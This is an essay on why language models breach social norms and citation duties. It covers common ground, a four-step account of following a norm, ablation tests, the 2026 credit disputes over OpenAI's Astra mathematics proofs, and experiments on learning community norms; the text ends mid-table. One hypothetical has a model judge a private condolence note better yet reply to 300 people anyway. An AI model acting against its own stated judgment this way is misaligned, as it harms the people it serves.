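# Why language models break etiquette and credit norms: missing capability, or missing context, senses and feedback

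## What etiquette requires of a speaker and what a language model has to work with

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Assistants built on such models write mail, run errands on a computer and prove theorems. They also make mistakes that a courteous newcomer would avoid. For example, an assistant may answer a private matter in public, or write up a proof without crediting the mathematician whose idea it uses, as happened in several disputes in 2026. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that models lack the ability to pick up a community's standards and keep to them. Others think that models have this ability but lack the background that people in a conversation share, the senses people use to judge a social situation, or the correction people get when they make a mistake.

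### Norms, etiquette and credit

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that a group upholds by approval and disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms include rules against theft and promise-breaking, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Many norms apply only to certain people, and norms don't have to be written down to work.

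Etiquette is the set of norms for considerate conduct in a particular setting, and some of those norms are arbitrary. Mourners wear black in some parts of the world and white in others, though neither colour is inherently sadder. But once a group has settled on a colour, wearing it shows respect for the bereaved, and ignoring it looks like indifference. So a considerate visitor still has to find out which colour the group wears.

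Professions have their own etiquette, much of it about the interests of colleagues. Attribution is part of it, and means saying whose idea, method or result one is using and not presenting it as one's own. Plagiarism is a serious breach, which the US National Science Foundation defines as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. The American Mathematical Society's *Authorial Integrity Policy* repeats this definition. The duty of attribution goes beyond avoiding plagiarism. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines (2005) define plagiarism as *knowingly* presenting someone else's discovery as one's own, but they also require mathematicians to try to know the work related to theirs, and to credit even unpublished and merely announced results. An author cannot claim independence because they missed a widely known result. The European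 Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) asks authors to check carefully whether their results are new, to publish a correction if they left out an attribution, and to declare any use of AI. So an honest author can still fail at attribution, and a model's missing citation can be called a failure without settling what the model intended.

The American Mathematical Society's guidelines are about as codified as etiquette gets, but a good deal is still missing. The Society describes them as incomplete and concedes that it cannot enforce them. Mathematicians mostly learn by working with other mathematicians how widely a result must circulate before ignorance of it stops being an excuse, and whether a remark over coffee earns a footnote or a co-authorship.

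### Why so much stays unwritten

Members of a group rarely need to have its norms in writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that preschool children pick up norms quickly and without explicit instruction. People also have no reason to write down a rule that everyone already follows.

Enforcement is often quiet too. A community's response to a breach is called a sanction, and it can be anything from silence to exclusion. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 Dutch adults report over two weeks any behaviour that struck them as immoral, unacceptable or improper, and what they did about it. Participants gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%, and could do more than one of these. When the participant was physically present, confrontation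 rose to 42.6%, about level with gossip. Victims confronted offenders far more often than bystanders did. People were less likely to confront an offender the more wrong they judged the act, and when they had little power relative to the offender. Many of these offences were surely more serious than a badly addressed email, so the percentages do not transfer directly to etiquette. But many people who breach etiquette are probably also never told, even when others hear about it.

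Groups also have norms about how to enforce norms, so scolding a mourner in front of the other guests for a small breach may well be ruder than the breach itself. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate how appropriate various responses to breaches were. Some of the breaches were as mundane as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. In countries where people rated ostracism and physical confrontation as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate.

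When a speaker's message is met with silence, it is hard for them to tell whether they have blundered. A speaker who is there in person may still notice that a colleague greets them less warmly afterward. A transcript of the same exchange would show only the unanswered message.

### What people in a conversation take for granted

Shared context, which philosophers and linguists call common ground, is what the people in an exchange all know and know that the others know. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) uses an example to distinguish it from information that people merely happen to share. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and then emails Barney the same thing. Both men now know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead sends one email to both, her visit is common ground between them.

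The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built the standard account on this idea. In its simplest version, which he sets out in *Common Ground* (2002), a proposition is common belief in a group when all members believe it, all believe that all believe it, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes what they *believe* to be common belief. They can be wrong about it, and a remark that rests on a wrong guess goes wrong even if every word is true.

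Nobody can hold an endless series of beliefs in mind. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a version in 1969 that does not require it. The psychologist Herbert Clark took up that version as the one people actually use, and Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*, states it as three conditions. A proposition *p* is common ground in a community if there is some basis *b* such that:

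1. every member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. *b* indicates to the members that *p*.

Betty's joint email is such a basis, and her two separate emails are not.

Clark also distinguishes communal common ground, which people share by belonging to the same community, from personal common ground, which they build up by dealing with each other. Strangers have no personal common ground. Norms belong mostly to the communal kind. In Clark's example, Americans take it for granted among themselves that one wears dark clothes to a funeral. To use communal common ground, a speaker has to work out which communities the other person belongs to, and people do this fast. In an experiment by Ellen Isaacs and Clark, pairs of people sorted postcards of New York landmarks, and after two postcards the participants could tell New Yorkers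 from others 85% of the time. In another study that Clark recounts, a student with a local accent asked passers-by the way to a Boston department store and got brief directions. The directions were longer when the student added "I'm from out of town", and also when the student didn't say this but put on a rural Missouri accent. A system that reads the question as text would get the sentence about being from out of town but not the accent.

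### What a model can draw on

A model gets its general knowledge from training text, which must include many etiquette manuals, advice columns and complaints about colleagues who reply to everyone. That knowledge has a cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the model, which launched in September 2026. Anything that has happened in a department or research group since the cutoff has to reach the model some other way.

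Such facts usually reach a model through its context window, the text and other input it can use while producing an answer. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The window of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, holds a million. Either could hold years of messages from a small mailing list, so relevant facts are seldom left out for lack of room. The user has to supply some of them, and the rest have to come from what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, the code around a model that assembles its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of state. If the harness passes on the body of an email but drops the header, the model has no list of recipients.

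Input also comes in kinds, or modalities, such as text, images, sound and video. Both of these models accept text and images and return text, so someone can give them a photograph of a room but would have to describe a tone of voice.

Learning etiquette also takes feedback, the signals that show a learner whether its conduct was right or wrong. A model gets most of its feedback in post-training, the stage after the initial training, when people or automated graders score its answers and further training shifts it towards answers that score well. OpenAI reports that its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Graders do not usually belong to the group whose customs are at stake. Van Duijn and colleagues see a growing role for learning during use. An assistant could then, in principle, learn from the people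 it deals with, if they react visibly and the harness keeps a record.

### Four steps from a norm to an action

Suppose a secretary emails a university department's 300-person mailing list to say that the husband of Maria, a retired colleague, has died. Tom, who is on the list, tells an AI assistant with access to his mailbox to reply and say how sorry he is. The assistant writes Maria a warm, personal note and sends it to all 300 addresses. People in this department write to the bereaved privately, and nobody answers Tom's email.

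Following a norm requires knowing it, recognising that it applies, having the facts needed to apply it, and acting on it. The note could have gone wrong at any of these steps.

- **Knowing the norm.** The model has no rule for condolences in a group like this one, or it has another group's rule. On some lists members do answer a notice of death in public, one after another, and a private note there might seem cold.
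- **Recognising that it applies.** Asked in the abstract where condolences should go, the model answers correctly. But this notice arrived between a room change and a call for exam questions, and the model handled it as one more message awaiting a reply.
- **Having the facts.** The model has the right rule and treats the notice as a bereavement. The address line reads "Department office", though, and nothing in the context window reveals that a reply to that address goes to 300 people.
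- **Acting on it.** Nothing is missing. The model may even write, in working through the request, that a private note would be better. It replies to the list anyway, because Tom asked it to "reply" and post-training had rewarded carrying out requests to the letter.

The 300 recipients see the same email in every case. People can also go wrong at each point. A newcomer from abroad may not know the custom, a colleague may be rushing to clear an inbox, someone may misread the address line, and someone else may know better but want an audience.

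Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich's influential model of human norm psychology, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has counterparts to knowing, recognising and acting. One mechanism spots signs of a norm and infers its content. Another stores the norm, detects when and to whom it applies, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who do not. Having the facts is not a separate stage in their model, perhaps because a person on the scene can usually see them. A language model often cannot, so having the facts needs to be a separate step here. For a language model, "acting" means only that the norm governs its output, whether or not it has motives.

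Attribution involves the same steps. An author has to know that a borrowed argument needs a citation, notice that this argument is borrowed, know which earlier paper it came from, and add the reference. The rival explanations predict failures at different steps. If models lack the ability to learn norms, we would expect them not to know the norm or not to recognise when it applies. If they lack context, they will be missing the facts, and sometimes the local norm as well. If they lack senses, they would have trouble recognising the situation and would miss some of the facts. With poor feedback, a model could learn the wrong norm, or learn the right one only weakly.

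### Telling the causes apart

Researchers have proposed more explanations for why language models break social norms than tests that could distinguish between them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work in which models judged social norms inconsistently, changing their verdicts when someone reworded or translated the question. The causes it lists for this broad kind of failure include the attention mechanism, learning from text alone without experience of the world, and post-training that works only on the surface. Many of the studies it cites tested older models, such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, so the failure rates may be out of date. The explanations are all still possible, and they imply different remedies.

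That suggests an experiment. An ablation compares performance with and without one input or component. Here the experimenter takes a case in which the model fails, supplies the input that seems to be missing, changes nothing else, runs both versions many times and compares the error rates. For Tom's email the comparisons might look like this:

| Suspected failure | What the experimenter changes | Result that would support the suspicion |
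|---|---|---|
| Knowing the norm | Adds the list's archive, where earlier notices of death drew no public replies | The note goes to Maria alone |
| Recognising that it applies | Asks the model what kind of message this is before it replies | The note goes to Maria alone, with no new facts supplied |
| Having the facts | Adds the number of recipients and Maria's own address | The note goes to Maria alone |
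| Acting on it | Adds nothing, and asks separately what the right conduct would be | The model describes the right conduct and still replies to the list |

Missing context is by far the easiest explanation to test. Stating the number of recipients takes one line of text, whereas supplying sound requires a model that accepts it, and supplying feedback requires another round of training, which produces a somewhat different model. A large number of positive results for missing context may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to test.

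The test is weak when the experimenter supplies the norm itself. If the prompt includes the sentence "in this department people send condolences privately", the assistant will very likely get it right, but only by following an instruction, which nobody doubted it could do. The disputed ability was finding out the rule without being told. Even a bare fact can act as a hint, since there is little reason to mention that an address reaches 300 people unless it matters. It is better to add the archive, which gives the model roughly what a newcomer would have had and leaves it to infer the norm. An equally long stretch of irrelevant mail is a fair control.

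Causes can also act together, and then testing them one at a time misleads. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of cases right with no help, 10% with the recipient count alone, 10% with the archive alone, and 90% with both. An experimenter who tests each input separately will conclude that neither matters. If instead either input alone is enough to reach 90%, whichever one the experimenter tries first will look like the only cause. To avoid both errors, the experimenter has to test every combination, which takes four conditions for two inputs and twice as many for each further input.

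### A narrower ability than intelligence

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Difficulty with reasoning therefore doesn't explain why such a system sends condolences to 300 people. The relevant ability is normative competence, which means working out from observation and interaction which norms a particular group enforces, and following them. This ability is now the subject of a research programme. Mathematics uses it very little because the validity of a proof, unlike the right place for a condolence, doesn't depend on who will read it.

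Even in humans, it is unclear how separate this ability is from general intelligence. Sripada and Stich propose that people have innate mental machinery dedicated to norms. Other researchers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think people acquire norms mostly through general-purpose learning, for instance by picking up statistical regularities in how members of their own group behave. Machines may not work as people do, but if norms require dedicated machinery, a model could do research mathematics and still lack an ability that a courteous child has. If general learning is enough, such a capable model should also manage etiquette when given the right things to learn from, and its blunders would point to gaps in what it was shown.

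## The 2026 disputes over credit in AI mathematics

The best-documented cases of a highly capable model leaving out credit come from research mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had proved, and within three days mathematicians were pointing to earlier work that the company had left out. On 8 September, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and a more bitter dispute followed. The proofs are correct, but there are disputes about whose ideas went into them and what OpenAI told the public.

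### Who wrote what

According to OpenAI's 1 August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Astra found the arguments for all ten problems for a total of about $2,000 in computing charges. Staff then worked with the same model to turn them into manuscripts. Astra also translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and wrote an account of how it found each solution. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the model reconstructed these accounts from reasoning traces that OpenAI kept private. Willison also wanted to see the prompts, which the release did not include.

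The model wrote the accounts of its own thinking, staff and the model wrote the manuscripts together, and OpenAI wrote the announcement. In the announcement, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. It also argues that attribution should reflect how a result came about, and that putting a human author's name on a machine's proof would misrepresent it. This argument concerns credit owed to the machine, and OpenAI makes no similar commitment there about credit owed to earlier mathematicians.

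Some specialists received the papers shortly before the release. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, reports getting one manuscript a couple of days ahead and being too busy to open it. Yuen had proved a weaker version of its theorem, on quantum games, in 2016, and was pleased to find that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper stops. But Yuen criticized the writing, because the manuscript covers routine set-up at length and then introduces the decisive step deep in Section 4 as if it were obvious. A reader who can't tell which step is new will also have trouble telling which steps come from earlier work and who should be credited for them.

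### The sphere-packing proof

One of the ten results lowers the general upper limit on how densely equal-sized balls can fill high-dimensional space. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* calls it the first such improvement since 1978.

The proof builds on a method of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which turns a suitable function into a limit on density. Take a function *f* on *n*-dimensional space and its Fourier transform *g*, which describes how to build *f* out of waves. Suppose that *f* and *g* have the same nonzero value at the origin, that *f* is never positive at distance *r* or more from the origin, and that *g* is never negative. Then no packing can fill more than this fraction of space:

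π^(n/2) / (n/2)! × (r/2)^n

A smaller *r* gives a better limit. But *f* determines *g*, so any change that improves one may spoil the other.

The Mellin transform makes the link between them easier to handle. For a function that depends only on the distance *x* from the origin, it is

F(s) = ∫ f(x) x^(s−1) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

If G is the Mellin transform of *g*, then

G(s) = π^(n/2−s) × Γ(s/2) / Γ((n−s)/2) × F(n−s),

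where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. In other words, one gets G from F by replacing *s* with *n* − *s* and multiplying by a known factor.

Cohn and Miller (2016) wrote down this identity in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* and used it to study the best possible functions in 8 and 24 dimensions. Their contribution was to apply the Mellin transform to functions of the Cohn–Elkies kind. They did not invent the identity, and they cite an existing theorem for the calculation.

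Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, found the same step near the top of the second page of OpenAI's text, presented as the work's first new idea with no reference to the 2016 paper. Miller's complaint, in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), is dated 3 August. Just before the complaint, Miller praises the model's accounts of how its ideas came together, and the page numbers seem to refer to that document. If so, the model wrote the passage, though staff may have edited it. But Miller also writes that OpenAI does not cite the 2016 paper, without limiting this to one document, and staff contributed to the manuscripts.

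Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the proof as hinging on the uncited argument. Miller's own note is more measured, praising the result as a show of great reasoning power and comparing OpenAI to an academic who proves something stunning while plagiarising "less-critical details". A tool borrowed for a proof still needs credit, and Miller notes that the literature on Cohn–Elkies functions is small.

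Miller suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or the model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that OpenAI can no longer find the right sources. Miller would "like to think" it was the second, since the company's history of plagiarism allegations fits the first uncomfortably well. But a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the 2016 paper as its first result. An hour later, the top result was OpenAI's own posting.

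The search shows that anyone who thought to look could easily have found the paper, but it is weaker evidence about the model. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether Astra could search the web while it worked or wrote. Without search, a model has only its training to rely on and can't look up which paper an idea came from, as an author can by checking notes. Both explanations may also be true, with the model unable to supply the source and the staff not checking for one.

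Miller is sure that the 2016 paper was in the training data, and asks what else could explain the similarity between the passages. Rediscovery could explain at least the mathematics, since the identity takes a short calculation that a system able to improve a limit from 1978 can surely do. Whether the system copied or rediscovered the step makes little difference to attribution, because an author who rediscovers a known step still has to credit the people who published it first.

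### The non-sofic group

The other disputed proof is in group theory. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians call a group sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew of a group that was not sofic until Astra found one more than 25 years later.

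Two earlier papers did a good deal of the work. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains how they fit in:

1. Kun (2016) studied finite graphs that approximate a group with "property (T)", a strong form of rigidity. After negligible changes, such graphs split into separate, well-connected pieces called expanders.
2. Kun and Andreas Thom (2019) showed that when a good approximation lives on a single expander, any group that commutes with the rigid one must itself resemble finite groups closely.
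3. Astra found a way to match up Kun's separate pieces and extract a single expander, to which the 2019 theorem applies.
4. Astra then chose a commuting group that does not resemble finite groups in the required way, a copy of what is known as Thompson's group V. If the whole group were sofic, this would be a contradiction.

In *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026), Francesco Fournier-Facio, a specialist at the University of Cambridge, built other non-sofic groups from Astra's central proposition by fairly standard methods. He took this as a sign that the proposition is the key novelty. In his view, the novelty lies more in its statement than in its proof, because experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it but might never have thought of stating it.

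Scientific American grouped this result with the sphere-packing proof as a case of using earlier ideas without properly citing them. That seems wrong about the manuscript, which, according to the Rényi Institute, names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two main inputs to this part of the proof. The institute would have had good reason to complain if its own researcher had gone uncredited, so its account is strong evidence. In the same Scientific American article, Fournier-Facio credits OpenAI's mathematicians with doing their best to attribute the ideas and blames the "big PR machine".

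The manuscript that the model and the staff produced therefore included the main credits, but the announcement gave readers the impression that there was nobody to credit. OpenAI originally wrote that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio objected in a footnote, citing the work of Kun and Thom, and records that OpenAI withdrew the claim on 3 August. OpenAI now describes the problems only as long-standing and open. The 2019 theorem, on which Astra's proof depends, is well within the decade. One could still defend the old wording on a narrow reading, since nobody had produced a non-sofic group before Astra did.

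Other mathematicians have been careful to credit OpenAI. *Centralizers of sofic approximations of Kazhdan groups* (Alekseev and Thom, 2026) cites the OpenAI proof by chapter and page. According to Fournier-Facio, the paper had already been circulating for a month.

### OpenAI's reply, and a further complaint

An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI planned to make "small updates" to the paper that week, in line with ordinary academic practice. Miller had found no contact address on the work and had tried other routes. On 16 August, Miller added to the note that OpenAI had still not replied.

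By then Miller had also made a harsher charge in the Scientific American article, calling OpenAI's treatment of earlier work deliberate and "completely systematic" and saying that it points to research misconduct. In the note, Miller reported having stopped reading after barely two pages and expected other researchers to find the same problem. One missing reference in two pages is weak evidence of a systematic practice, and the non-sofic manuscript is evidence against one. Whether the word "plagiarism" fits also depends on intent under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, but not under the National Science Foundation's definition.

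Thom's complaint came later and concerned conversations with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on matching expanders and on extending the results with Kun. The Rényi Institute identifies matching expanders as Astra's new contribution. Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. OpenAI's reply, as Thom quotes it, was one line to the effect that this had not happened. In September Thom called that answer dishonest because, in Thom's view, it addressed only direct access. Thom had switched off the setting that allows training on chats on 29 June, but this did not affect earlier chats. Thom does not claim to have proof that the conversations were used and has asked OpenAI to explain the basis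 for its denial. If they were used, the missing credit would be for unpublished ideas, which a web search could not have found.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that this can happen, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth.

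About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released related results, obtained with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and a great deal of help from language models. One result was a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy is to add up an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows so that the total breaks down. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's construction needed a rough external force, which the prize problem does not allow. The remaining step was to get the same effect with a smooth force.

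In a statement on releasing the results, Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa prominent credit and argued that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions Navier, Stokes and Jean Leray, who worked on their equations in the 1930s, but neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. This omission doesn't show whether the proof's reference list cites them.

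Besides setting the question, OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents from other problems to this one, and prompted them with an Euler solution that other agents had found. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded, 88 hours after the first launch, had about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could presumably read the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

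Most of the quarrel was about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI acknowledges that it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the two. They had used OpenAI's Codex, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had accessed their Codex sessions or trained on them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when Buckmaster asked again about training. Buckmaster stressed in a statement that this was not an accusation and that Buckmaster didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data.

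OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It points out that the proofs differ considerably and that its own Euler result involves no external force, while theirs does. It also acknowledges that they were first to the Euler result with a force. On training, it first wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. That period includes August, when the pair had their breakthrough, but not the rest of the year they had spent on the problem. OpenAI also did not mention Alpöge's prompts in that statement.

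The two sides also disagree about the private talks before the release. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit and apologises for one remark. The talks were between people, so what happened in them is evidence about how a company behaves in a race for priority, but hardly any about a model's knowledge of etiquette.

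### Rules for a new kind of author

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint, that Claude's record elliptic curves used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun that was not credited. If the complaint is right, the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

A group of mathematicians had anticipated such disputes in the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which they issued in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to SiliconANGLE, the declaration accuses AI companies of using published papers without permission, avoiding peer review and putting proof and attribution at risk. It also affirms that authors are human. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this as a political position that doesn't have to follow from an abstract concept of an author. Several mathematicians had declined to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid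 proof should sometimes count as its author.

Authorship matters in practice because professional codes place the duty to cite on authors. If the model is the author, no mathematical society can reprimand it for failing to cite, and if nobody is the author, the duty may fall on no one. OpenAI took responsibility for correctness, but Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so a proof that credits no one can still pass.

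### The model or the company

The misleading announcement was fairly clearly the company's responsibility, because the company decided what to tell the public and had a manuscript that named the earlier work. There was a precedent in October 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, reports that the model had taken the answers from the internet, and Weil deleted the post. The episode suggests that OpenAI's models could find published mathematics when they were able to search the web.

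The Mellin transform is the harder case. OpenAI is responsible for the missing citation whatever the cause, since its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and it published everything under its own name. But several different causes could have led to the same omission. The model may have treated the step as too standard to need a reference. It may not have noticed that the idea was borrowed, or it may have noticed but had no way to name the paper. It may have known the paper and left it out because its training had rewarded confident exposition more than careful credit. Or it may have supplied a reference that someone cut.

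Human authors leave out citations too. Fournier-Facio posted a first version of the non-sofic note on the evening of OpenAI's announcement, and two colleagues, Goulnara Arzhantseva and Marcin Kotowski, pointed out missing references, which the later version includes. Fournier-Facio remarks that this kind of correction only works when a paper names its author and gives an email address, and contrasts this with OpenAI's paper. So a missing reference in a first draft is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability that people have. The evidence would be stronger if models left out far more references than people do under the same conditions. These disputes cannot establish that, because they came to light when someone recognised their own work or a colleague's, and nobody has counted the references that OpenAI's papers got right.

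Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), quotes Alpöge as having obtained five of the ten results within a day with Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. The five did not include the sphere-packing limit or the non-sofic group, and Claude and Astra found essentially the same argument for only one of them. Evidently a model can prove theorems of this kind without access to papers, in which case it also has no reference list to copy. But Alpöge was testing whether Claude could find the proofs, and didn't report whom it credited.

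The companies hold most of the missing evidence. Woit (2026) argues in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should adopt a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to publish how they got the result, including the prompts, their dates and the training data. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, set up to advise OpenAI, has also called for the release of such details and has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If the model's first draft of the sphere-packing pages were released, researchers could check it for a reference to Cohn and Miller. If there was none, finding out why would take a further test, such as giving the model their paper and having it write the pages again.

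## The view that models cannot learn norms from a community

Giving a model the paper it failed to cite would test whether it lacked context. On another view, even a successful test would fix one reference but not the underlying problem, which is that the model can't find out what the next community expects. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is the leading proponent of this view. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, she told the audience that any of them could land in any human community, at any point in time, and work out its norms by observing how people behave.

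Developers mostly take a different route, training the model on preferences collected from people or on written principles. Hadfield gives the example of an image generator that has learned it is bad to draw only white men, and then produces ill-judged pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have known better, or would have asked what the pictures were for.

### Why a list of norms is not enough

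Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out the theory in *Building AI for the democratic matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their account, a group has a norm when its members reliably punish the same behaviour. Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone. Members who can predict the punishment avoid the behaviour out of self-interest. So a norm is a pattern in what people currently do, and a newcomer has to learn it by seeing what the group punishes and what it lets pass.

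No list of norms could keep up, because norms differ between groups and can shift within a few meetings. A general rule also leaves gaps that a community fills only when a case comes up. The three conclude that an agent has to read the norms around it when it acts, and that this ability "cannot be pre-loaded".

Hadfield and other researchers call arbitrary norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, "silly" rules. Such rules may be useful. Köster and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found that simulated agents got better at enforcing and obeying a useful taboo when their group also had a silly rule. But silly rules are harder for a newcomer to infer. A newcomer can guess that a group of foragers will have some rule about sharing food, but can't work out which hat to wear by thinking about what is good for the group.

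The essay also gives a formal definition of normative competence. Let θ stand for everything about a group's norms: which actions it permits, how members respond to violations, and how people behave as a result. An agent is ε-competent over a range of such groups if, on average,

V(an agent that knows θ) − V(this agent) ≤ ε,

where V is what an agent achieves after subtracting the cost of any sanctions. The agent doesn't have to know the norms on arrival, but it must do nearly as well as one that did. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, then even an ideal learner pays for the first mistake, and ε cannot be zero. Competence is also separate from compliance, which means keeping to the norms even when nobody would punish a breach.

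None of this shows that language models can't learn norms from a community. Training text contains many accounts of newcomers learning the norms of schools, courts and regiments, and a model might have learned the general skill from those accounts. In the talk, Hadfield called it an open question whether models could work out a new rule without special machinery, and described early plans for an experiment.

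### A newcomer in a debating community

In October 2026, Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, published *Reading the Room*. They put a newcomer into a small community of language models that answer difficult multiple-choice questions together. The two established members ran on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The newcomer ran on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is tiny by 2026 standards.

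In each run, the community had one norm from a set of 48. The researchers adapted 38 of these from a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as including a dagger symbol, using the word "true" exactly twice or staying under 30 words. The other ten used invented words, such as starting every message with "gramblix" or writing "velmish" instead of "a". The norms were meant to be ones a newcomer could follow only by learning them during the run. That is true of "gramblix", but less clearly of a norm like writing at least three paragraphs, which models often do anyway.

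A run covered 50 questions, and each question went roughly like this:

1. The newcomer and the two members each write an answer with their reasoning. The members follow the norm in everything they write.
2. If the newcomer's latest message satisfies the norm, it receives the members' answers and reasoning. Otherwise it receives only the words "No response."
3. The newcomer revises its answer, and the exchange repeats for three rounds.

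The newcomer starts by only watching the members talk to each other, and takes part more and more as the run goes on. Seeing the members' reasoning helps it answer correctly, so it has something to gain from complying.

In the basic version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to help it. It rarely satisfied the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. But its instructions never mentioned a norm. They told it to find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if other agents seemed unwilling to engage, which suggests that it should be more tactful. The result still counts against the models, because a person who kept getting "No response" would probably start to wonder what the others were doing differently. But it shows that the models didn't look for a norm, and leaves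 open whether they could have found one.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a second model edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit reads transcripts of the members' conversations and edits the draft to match them.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, and then edits the draft to satisfy that description.
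- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal, and looks for the smallest rule that explains the difference.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of its own best guess and of what each member seems to believe and enforce, and combines these into a revised rule after every debate.

The modules helped a great deal. Direct Edit did best, satisfying the norm about 61% of the time on average. Results also varied with the model inside the module. Across the designs, Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Infer + Edit worked only 6% and 12% of the time with the two weaker models, but 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B.

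Results also varied widely by type of norm:

| Type of norm | Example | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Small insertion | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Invented word at a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
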